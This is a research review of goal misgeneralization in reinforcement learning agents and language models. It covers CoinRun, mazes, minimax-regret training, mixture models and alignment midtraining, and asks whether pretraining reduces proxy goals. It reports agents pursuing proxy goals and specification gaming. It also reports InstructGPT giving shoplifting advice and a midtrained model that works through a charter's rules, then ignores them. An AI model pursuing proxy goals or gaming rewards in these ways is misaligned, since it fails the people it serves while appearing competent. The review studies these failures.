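# Whether pretrained world models and language grounding reduce proxy-goal learning in agents

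## What is a proxy goal, and how does an agent come to learn one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions based on observations is the agent's policy. Designers choose the reward to match their intended goal, which is what they want the agent to bring about. But the algorithm uses only the training situations, and a different goal may call for exactly the same behaviour in those. Such a goal is called a proxy goal if it calls for different behaviour in other situations.

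The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well trained agents handle unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

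In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible spot, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

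The reward was correct, giving 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount in every training level. Training is called confounded when the intended goal and a proxy always or nearly always call for the same behaviour.

"Go right" is the researchers' description of the agent's goal, but other descriptions fit the same behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin had always been next to. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so "go right" was the better description, at least for the part of the agent that picks actions (the actor). The training method also uses a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to states just short of the wall, and the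 presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and critic had learned different proxies despite sharing a visual network and a reward, so examining only one component may not reveal an agent's goal.

In another game, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. It kept doing so when the researchers placed the cheese at random. They then changed the training, placing the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The problem was easier to fix in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training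 levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and more random placement helped further. This may be because an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner will usually end up near the cheese, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

A variant of the maze removed location as a cue by training the mouse on a yellow diagonal line in random positions. In the test, the mouse had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

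### Goal misgeneralization, incompetence and bad rewards

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization: in a new environment the agent earns little reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. On one explanation the path comes from an agent aiming at some reward R, on the other from a "device" d, a mere table of responses with no aim. With prior probabilities η over rewards and over devices, the two explanations give the path the probabilities

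p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Goal misgeneralization then means that the agent earns low reward in the test and p_agt > p_dev on average. The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a small grid world. A path straight to the goal's former location was classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and a mostly random path with probability 0.07. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so the formula is more useful for clarifying the concept than for testing agents.

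Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system and adds a condition. In the new setting, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. A system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, though they call this test provisional. The definition does not require the system to represent or desire a goal.

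The added condition could change how the coin example is classified. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position might not recognize it elsewhere. If a little extra training could not get the agent to fetch a coin from the middle of a level, the stricter definition would count this as a capability failure, even if the agent runs purposefully to the right. An agent that fails to recognize the target can behave just like one that recognizes it but doesn't pursue it, and improving perception will fix only the first problem.

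Shah and colleagues use a single agent to show the difference between incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the outset, and in training it had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included those penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which shows that competently pursuing a proxy goal can be more harmful than a failure of capability.

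Reward misspecification is a different problem, in which the reward was wrong from the start. It is called specification gaming when an agent exploits the flaw. The agent scores well on the reward but the designers dislike the result, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent scores badly, in the new situation, on the same reward that trained it. The two problems can also occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly from it (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

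Outside toy games, it can be hard to tell whether bad behavior comes from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have included few harmful questions, so that "be informative" had always fitted the ratings. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the fault lay in the reward and this is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

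### What a score leaves out

If an agent's score falls when the coin moves, the character may have died, got stuck, or run to the end of the level and waited there. The page *coinrun videos*, which accompanies the work of Shah and colleagues, shows an agent that dodges the monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, for a reward of zero. An early death also earns zero. In slides on their experiments, Langosco and colleagues produce a plain capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image. Researchers therefore have to count the outcomes separately. Langosco and colleagues distinguish runs in which the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end from runs in which it misses the coin but reaches the end.

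A respectable score can also mislead, because coins often lie in the path of an agent that isn't seeking them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues made the same check by rendering the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have, so some coin-seeking may survive confounded training. The gap is small in all three studies, and detecting it requires a baseline that ignores the coin.

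Diagnosing goal misgeneralization requires measuring the agent's success at both the intended goal and the suspected proxy in the same episodes, the score of a policy that cannot perceive the target, and some evidence that the agent could have done the intended task in those episodes. It also helps to run counterfactual tests, which change one thing, such as the coin's position or a written instruction, and leave everything else the same. If a test changes the coin's position, the colours and the enemies all at once, any of those changes could explain a drop in the score.

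### Why training does not rule the proxy out

A toy example from Shah and colleagues has numbers small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a value, θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night, and looks for weights θ under which her choices always come out on top. In one training case she took a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her choice tells the assistant that

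7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 4θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night, and
7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 8θ_cost + θ_stops.

Alice's true weights, (−1, −5, −3), satisfy both conditions and mean that she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. But the weights (1, −5, 2), which describe somebody who likes expensive night flights, satisfy them too. A second training case has the same structure and rules out neither set. In both cases, every flight she turned down had a stop, so a strong dislike of stops explains all her choices and leaves the other two weights almost unconstrained. An agent that learns the second set can therefore choose the new flight Alice would like least.

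*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, and a training procedure may return any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma shows only that this is possible, not how likely it is. In practice, which goal the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to find some solutions sooner than others, and partly on chance in the random starting point.

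Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favour a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or when it gives the agent more frequent successes along the way. A direction, for example, is presumably simpler than an object that could be anywhere. In their game Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

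### Disambiguating examples

The obvious fix is to add disambiguating examples to the training, which are cases where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle. These examples don't have to cover every situation. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed.

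*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy if disambiguating levels, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, are rare enough. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training, and rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each disambiguating level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops slightly short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy is therefore a possible result of training. The same policy can do very badly after deployment, where disambiguating situations may be the norm.

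Their alternative is to stop averaging. The regret of a policy in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward that the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ now stands for a level and V for the expected reward. Minimax-regret training sets an adversary to choose the levels with the highest regret and trains the policy on those. If the policy runs past the coin, its regret is highest exactly where the coin lies elsewhere, and the adversary will serve up more such levels. In the ideal case some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret at all, so a policy within ε of that ideal loses at most ε on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary, including the mixture it meets after training.

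The experiments used three grid mazes: cheese usually in a corner, cheese usually on a dish (the proxy being to go to the dish), and a version of Keys and Chests. The share of disambiguating levels ran from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and the tests consisted of disambiguating levels only. The researchers compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws levels in fixed proportions.
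- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels, which gives it more levels of a useful kind.

Domain randomization produced proxy-seeking agents until the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. These differences suggest that no single percentage is safe for every game. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer examples, and all of them succeeded at 1% in the corner maze. When ACCEL had an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, it succeeded at every positive share tested in all three games.

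That last condition is hard to meet, because exact regret isn't known outside a toy maze. When ACCEL estimated regret from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than plain domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely gets high rewards by chance in that environment's disambiguating levels, so the estimate was too low in the levels that mattered. The method also assumes that training can reach disambiguating levels and that the reward in them is correct. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one. A variant whose edits could do so prevented the agent from learning the proxy goal even when training started with no disambiguating levels, but the designers had supplied the means of generating them.

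All of this assumes that someone can think of the missing cases, or at least build a space of levels that contains them. Shah and colleagues see this as the core difficulty, because many features of the world will always happen not to vary during training. No one can yet reliably predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new environment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as an open question and studies it in a deliberately simple world, where agents train on one goal object or on two in sequence.

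### Where knowledge from elsewhere can enter

The CoinRun agent learned from the game's pixels and rewards alone. A person playing the same game would already know that coins are for collecting, and would probably not need to see one in an odd place to work out the goal. Pretraining is meant to give an agent some of this background by training it on large general data, such as photographs, video or text, before it trains on its own task. Shah and colleagues list pretraining among the methods that often make systems more robust, but they do not test whether it changes the goal an agent learns. Pretraining can be applied in four places: perception, prediction, task description and reward.

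Pretraining affects perception through the encoder, the part of the network that turns a raw image into a shorter list of numbers (features) that the rest of the agent uses. A pretrained encoder may already distinguish objects that the game alone would never have taught it to separate, such as a coin and the wall beside it. It may also help the agent handle nuisance features, which are irrelevant things, such as background or lighting, that vary without serving as a proxy for the goal. However, an agent that can handle a new background may still not head for the coin.

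A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. An agent can use one to simulate actions before taking them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) distinguishes the world model from the reward model, which ranks the predicted outcomes. A planner needs both, and general data about how things move is most directly relevant to the world model.

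An instruction-conditioned policy receives a written task description along with its observations. To use the description, the agent needs language grounding, a learned connection between words and the objects, states and actions they refer to. In robotics, such a policy is usually a vision-language-action model, which is built on a pretrained model of images and text and outputs motor actions. An agent may understand "get the coin" correctly and still not act on it. If the coin lay at the end of every training level, a policy that ignored the instruction and went to the end would have earned full reward. Shah and colleagues report a language model that pursued a proxy goal even though its prompt stated the task.

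Finally, a pretrained model can provide the reward by grading what the agent did against a description of the task. This is attractive when designers cannot write the reward as a formula, and the model might also recognize success in situations that nobody listed beforehand. But the agent could also learn an evaluator proxy, which is the goal of getting a good judgement from whoever or whatever does the grading.

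## Why would earlier training change which goal an agent learns?

In CoinRun, the agent earned the same reward whether it was seeking the coin or just running right, so its inductive bias largely determined which goal it learned. The argument for pretraining is that it changes this bias by altering what the agent already tends to do when training on the task begins, and which features of its input it can most easily connect with reward. A network that has already learned from millions of photographs or pages of text has different tendencies from one that starts with random weights, so the two could play the same levels, earn the same rewards and still learn different goals.

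A network that rarely does something at first might still learn it after a few successes, because it already has the concepts it needs. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* tentatively suggests that values common in the pretraining text may be easier to teach, since the model only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents in detail. Similarly, an agent that already has a concept of a coin might only need to connect it with reward, while an agent without one has to build it from pixels.

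None of this guarantees that pretraining helps. Footage of platform games shows many characters collecting coins and at least as many running to the right, so pretraining on it could make both goals easier to learn.

### How a head start grows

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a simple model of starting tendencies. They treat an agent as a mixture of fixed policies. Given an input x, the agent produces an output y with probability

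π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x),

where the weight w_i is how often the agent acts on policy i. Reinforcement learning leaves the policies alone and changes only the weights. To keep the weights positive and adding up to 1, the model writes them in terms of unrestricted numbers η_i, called logits:

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

If policy i earns r_i on average in training, the whole agent earns R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i. Training by gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on R̄, and differentiating gives

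dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

Training makes an agent use a policy more often if that policy earns more reward than the agent's current average. This happens faster if the agent already uses the policy often, because more of the credit then goes to that policy.

Their Proposition 2.1 covers the case where the policies do not all earn the same reward. The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest earner goes to zero in the long run. If two policies tie for the highest reward but one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing.

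The second conclusion takes two lines to derive. The logarithm of the ratio of two weights is just the difference between their logits, because the denominators cancel: ln(w_i/w_j) = η_i − η_j. Subtracting the two rates of change and setting both rewards to r* gives

d/dt ln(w_i/w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄).

The first factor is positive for whichever policy is ahead, and the second is positive as long as the agent still spends some of its time on worse policies. So the policy that is ahead pulls further ahead, even though the other is just as good by the only measure that training uses.

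Suppose an agent begins reinforcement learning in CoinRun with a weight of 0.30 on seeking the coin, 0.10 on running right and 0.60 on wandering. The first two policies earn 1 in every level and wandering earns 0, so the average reward is 0.40. The log ratio of coin-seeking to running right then grows at a rate of (0.30 − 0.10)(1 − 0.40) = 0.12. When the average reward reaches 0.89, the weights are about 0.79 for coin-seeking and 0.10 for running right. When it reaches 0.97, they are about 0.91 and 0.06, so the ratio between them has grown from 3:1 at the start to 14:1.

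Swapping the first two weights doesn't change the average reward curve, because both policies still earn 1. But the agent now ends up running right 91% of the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how large the leader's advantage eventually becomes. In this example it grows without limit, though ever more slowly. The changes in the three logits always add up to zero, so as the logit for wandering falls without limit, another must rise without limit, and that one is the leader's.

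Whether the lead grows depends on the update rule. Ordinary gradient ascent enlarges it. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and the same researchers point out that this keeps the ratio between two equally rewarded policies fixed. The head start still affects the result, since an agent that starts with a three-to-one ratio would finish with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

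### Adding levels that separate the goals

Examples that distinguish the two goals change the long-run result. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the levels, and an agent running right misses it there, then running right earns 0.98 on average while coin-seeking still earns 1. The first part of the proposition then implies that coin-seeking eventually wins, whichever policy started ahead.

The end can be a long way off. Take the unlucky start, with 0.10 on coin-seeking and 0.30 on running right. The average reward is 0.394, and the log ratio of coin-seeking to running right changes at a rate of

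0.10 × (1 − 0.394) − 0.30 × (0.98 − 0.394) ≈ −0.115.

Without the extra levels, the rate would have been −0.12, so adding them barely slows the proxy's gain over coin-seeking. In the equations, the average reward reaches 0.9 after about 11 units of training time. The proxy's lead peaks at about forty to one, and coin-seeking does not overtake it until about 2,500 units. Stopping training when the reward levelled off would therefore produce an agent that runs to the right. From this starting point, coin-seeking would lose ground at the first step unless at least half of all levels were disambiguating.

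Here too, the update rule matters a lot. Under natural gradient ascent, coin-seeking gains at a steady rate of 0.02 from the start and catches up after ln 3 / 0.02, or about 55 units.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that disambiguating levels can be too rare to rule out the proxy, and in the mixture model the threshold depends on the starting weights. An agent whose starting weights favour the intended goal may need no disambiguating levels, while one whose weights favour the proxy may need a great many. This is the best theoretical case for pretraining, because it could reduce the number of special cases that designers have to think of. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for a correct reward in those cases, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be wrong there. If the errors rewarded the proxy, the same equation would favour the proxy.

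### What fixed policies leave out

The example generously assumed that coin-seeking had a weight of 0.30 before training began. An agent that starts with random parameters has no coin-seeking policy to select, so it has to build one. Whether it does may depend on which policy it can build sooner, which a model of fixed policies cannot predict. In a real network, the policies also share most of their parameters, so strengthening one alters the others, and further training can damage features learned in pretraining.

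An experiment on mathematics problems shows that starting frequencies do not fully determine which behaviour reinforcement learning favours. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained 150-million-parameter language models on a mixture of datasets with different styles of worked solution, then applied reinforcement learning. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the style of TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training problems, it had switched to the TinyGSM style, which generally gave these models better results. This fits the first part of the proposition, since the better policy replaced the more common one.

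The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The model's initial mix of styles stayed similar, but during reinforcement learning it now converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its final score was lower than before. The pretraining data therefore affected the outcome in a way that the initial mix of outputs did not reveal. A designer who estimated the weights by sampling the pretrained model's behaviour could still have predicted the wrong style.

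### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that resemble their mixture. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers wrote answers for two characters, Alice and Bob, who each begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The researchers then trained the model to imitate 1,500 of these transcripts, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Afterward, it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

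The model then went through reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. It earned reward for correct answers, regardless of the name it gave, but it came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model can't have lost the ability to answer, because the questions were the same under both labels and it still answered them under the label it was trained on.

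Alice's share of the answers doubled, so accuracy should have roughly doubled too, but it didn't. The researchers attribute this to always measuring the model's single most likely output, which magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs at random instead, accuracy under label A went from 0.30 to 0.60.

The effect doesn't depend on model size. With Gemma 3 27B, accuracy under the trained label rose from 46.4% to 91.8%, and accuracy under the other label again fell to zero. The effect doesn't depend on names either. In another version, the two policies reasoned in different languages, English and Chinese, and the reward ignored the language. After training on the label that the Chinese-reasoning policy answered, the share of Chinese reasoning under the other label rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy there fell from 55% to 11%. A version that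 replaced the labels with two sets of questions, on science and reading comprehension, showed the same pattern.

These experiments mostly test the first half of the proposition. Bob earns nothing under label A, so the reward separates the two policies even though it is not applied to their behaviour under label B. The argument about proxies requires two policies that earn equal reward, and a further experiment includes such a pair. Its labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The transcripts came 80% from a policy with a cutoff of 2024, 15% from one with a cutoff of 2025 and 5% from one with a cutoff of 2026. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies answer equally well. Afterwards, the 2025 policy accounted for 81% of the model's outputs and the 2026 policy for at most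 19%, so the 2025 policy's lead had grown from three to one in the transcripts to at least four to one. The second half of the proposition predicts this result, but one experiment with a single starting ratio is weak support.

A second round of training, on questions labelled 2026, moved 96% of outputs to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero, because no policy in the mixture answered them.

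The researchers put these policies into the model by hand and don't claim that ordinary pretraining produces such tidy ones. The construction shows that reinforcement learning on a correct reward can select a bundle of behaviour, including parts that don't affect the reward. Artificial mixtures can't show how often this happens in models that weren't built for the purpose.

### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

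In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained agents to reach an object in small mazes, then looked at which objects the agents would seek afterwards. Each object had a colour and a shape. An agent that learns to reach a red cross in mazes with nothing else worth reaching could be seeking red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object, and it would get the same reward in each case.

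The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal object and 96 on two goals in succession. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs that four colours and six shapes allow. One colour and two of the shapes had never appeared in training. The agents chose fairly consistently, although training had not taught them how to choose between two objects. The researchers gave each object a score, like a chess player's rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs. The scores then predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

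Some features attracted the agents much more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. The agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses over red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. The same kind of training, with the same reward, therefore led one agent to pursue a shape and another to pursue a colour, depending on which feature stood out to the network.

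Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. Early goals also interfered with new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did.

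Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model. They describe an object by a list φ of zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape. A list w of ten numbers summarises what the agent has learned to value, and a matrix S makes some features easier to learn than others. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, and the agent goes to it rather than to nothing with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on a goal φ_g raises the goal's value to a target, 1/τ, and then has no further effect:

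w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ_g · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g.

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which the goal's current value falls below the target. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. When training switches to a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. The agent now values diamonds more than crosses, even though it trained on crosses last, because red already supplied half the target value and left less for cross to gain.

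The mixture model behaves similarly, since its weights change more slowly as the average reward approaches the maximum. In both models, an agent that already earns the reward for the wrong reason is under little pressure to find a better one.

The maze data give a rough estimate of how much history matters. The full model had an error of 0.151 in predicting the agents' choices, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training and 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that included both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. This suggests that what an agent had trained on at any time mattered a good deal, but the order in which it met its goals added little on average. Order did make a clear difference when the two goals shared a feature.

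### From small networks to pretrained ones

These agents were small convolutional networks with 4.8 million parameters, and all of them started from random weights. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one random start per agent. The agents' strong bias toward shape probably reflects that network design, which earlier research had found to favour shape over colour. More importantly, their "earlier training" was reinforcement learning on another goal in the same mazes, whereas pretraining on photographs or text doesn't reward the network for reaching anything. The experiments therefore support the claim that a network's history can determine which goal it learns when more than one fits the training, but they don't show whether general knowledge has this effect or which goal it would favour.

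Language models offer a closer comparison. In a step called midtraining, developers train a pretrained model on further documents before they fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if their midtraining documents differed. In a toy example, they trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for America. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese, and each generalized the value from its own documents.

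Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran the experiment on a larger scale and in a form close to the coin problem. A language model acts as a clerk that assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) describing clerks of one kind or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price conflicted, the model trained on charter-following clerks followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on cost-cutting clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

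The near-symmetry of those figures shows that earlier training entrenched profit-seeking about as readily as rule-following. It resolved the ambiguity in favour of whichever goal it had contained. Pretraining could therefore protect an agent from a proxy goal, but it could also make one harder to dislodge.

How hard a learned goal is to reverse depends on the training that follows. The researchers replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. That is a much quicker reversal than the mixture model gave for the same share of disambiguating levels. One likely reason is that the new examples showed the model the right choice directly, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices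 the agent tries, and an agent with an entrenched proxy seldom tries anything else.

The documents had much less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the examples. In a different model, Gemma 4 26B, midtraining on the charter gave a 34% uplift in charter-following after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning in this way came to prefer the cheapest crew by a small majority, regardless of which documents they had been trained on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. Since the agents discussed here learn mostly by reinforcement, these results are a reason not to expect a large effect from training on documents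 alone.

A model can also know a goal without pursuing it. When Baines and colleagues let the charter model reason in writing before choosing, it often worked through the charter's criteria and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, but it still picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

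## Do pretrained visual features make agents rely less on misleading cues?

Most experiments on pretrained vision in agents change nuisance features, which are unrelated to reward, like the background of a CoinRun level. The agent only has to play as well as it did before the change. Moving the coin tests a different ability, because the end of the level predicted reward throughout training. An agent that goes for the moved coin has to reject a cue that had always worked.

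A small calculation shows how training treats different kinds of cue. Suppose an agent predicts reward from a coin feature g, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and some other cue c. The reward depends only on the coin, so the right prediction is g. The agent predicts ag + bc, and its mean squared error in training depends on how the cue behaved there:

- If c varies independently of g, with the same mean and variance, the error is (1 − a)² + b².
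- If c stays at 0, the error is (1 − a)².
- If c always equals g, the error is (1 − a − b)².

When the cue varies independently, the error reaches zero only at a = 1 and b = 0, so training on the task is enough to teach the agent to ignore the cue. When the cue is constant, training leaves b at its starting value, and the agent may go wrong as soon as the cue changes. When the cue always matches the coin, any a and b that add up to 1 give zero error, including a = 0 and b = 1, which ignores the coin. Pretraining can help most easily when the cue is constant, because it only has to provide a good starting value of b, which later training won't change.

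The definition that Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, give for their benchmark makes clear what such tests leave out. They split the state of the environment into a part s₁ that the agent can control, such as the position of its limbs, and a part s₂ that it can't, such as the background and the camera angle. The two parts develop separately:

T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a) T₂(s₂′ | s₂),

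where T is the probability of the next state s′ after action a. The reward depends on s₁ alone. If the designers also draw the backgrounds at random, no background can stand in for the goal, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would reject one that did.

### Agents in changed scenes

*RRL* (Shah and Kumar, 2021) describes an early and simple way to give an agent pretrained visual features. The researchers took ResNet-34, an image network trained to sort 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, removed its last layer and froze the rest. The frozen network turned each camera image into 512 numbers, which went, along with joint readings, to a policy controlling a simulated robot hand. The policy learned to hammer a nail, open a door, turn a pen and move an object, first from 25 human demonstrations and then from reward. After training, the researchers moved the light, recoloured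 objects or put a new object in the scene. Under every change, the policy did better than one trained with FERM, a method that learns its visual features from the task's own images. But FERM was less stable on these tasks even in unchanged scenes, and it uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner comparison in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PIE-G, puts a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet in front of DrQ-v2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a brick. In the training scene, agents earned about the same reward with the pretrained network (199) as without it (204). When the researchers changed the colour of the arm, the agent with the pretrained network earned 122 and the other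 earned 29. When they also changed the colour of the platform, the rewards fell to 44 and 0.8, respectively.

In a harder test, the agents learned to make simulated figures walk, run or handle objects in one plain scene. The researchers then replaced the background with fast-changing video and removed the visible ground. Across six tasks, PIE-G scored 55% higher on average than SVEA, the best method without pretraining. Nearly all of that gain came from four tasks, and in the other two it was about 2%. With milder video backgrounds, PIE-G had the highest score in only two of the six tasks. Both methods also trained on artificially altered images, which supply some of the variety that a single scene lacks, so pretraining can't account for all of PIE-G's performance here.

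Yuan and colleagues also rebuilt RRL on their own learning algorithm and tested it in the harder scenes. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Task | SVEA, no pretraining | RRL | PIE-G, encoder also trained on the task | PIE-G, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 377 | 46 | 455 | 600 |
| Cheetah, running | 105 | 29 | 122 | 154 |
| Walker, standing | 834 | 154 | 771 | 852 |

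RRL and PIE-G both use frozen networks trained on the same photographs, but RRL did far worse than the agent without pretraining, while PIE-G did better. Yuan and colleagues point to two design choices. RRL takes its features from the end of the network, whereas PIE-G takes them from the second of four main stages, where they still preserve the walker's outline. Using the fourth stage instead cut PIE-G's reward for walking in recoloured scenes from 884 to 306. PIE-G also keeps updating the averages the network uses to normalise its features, which helps it adjust to a new scene.

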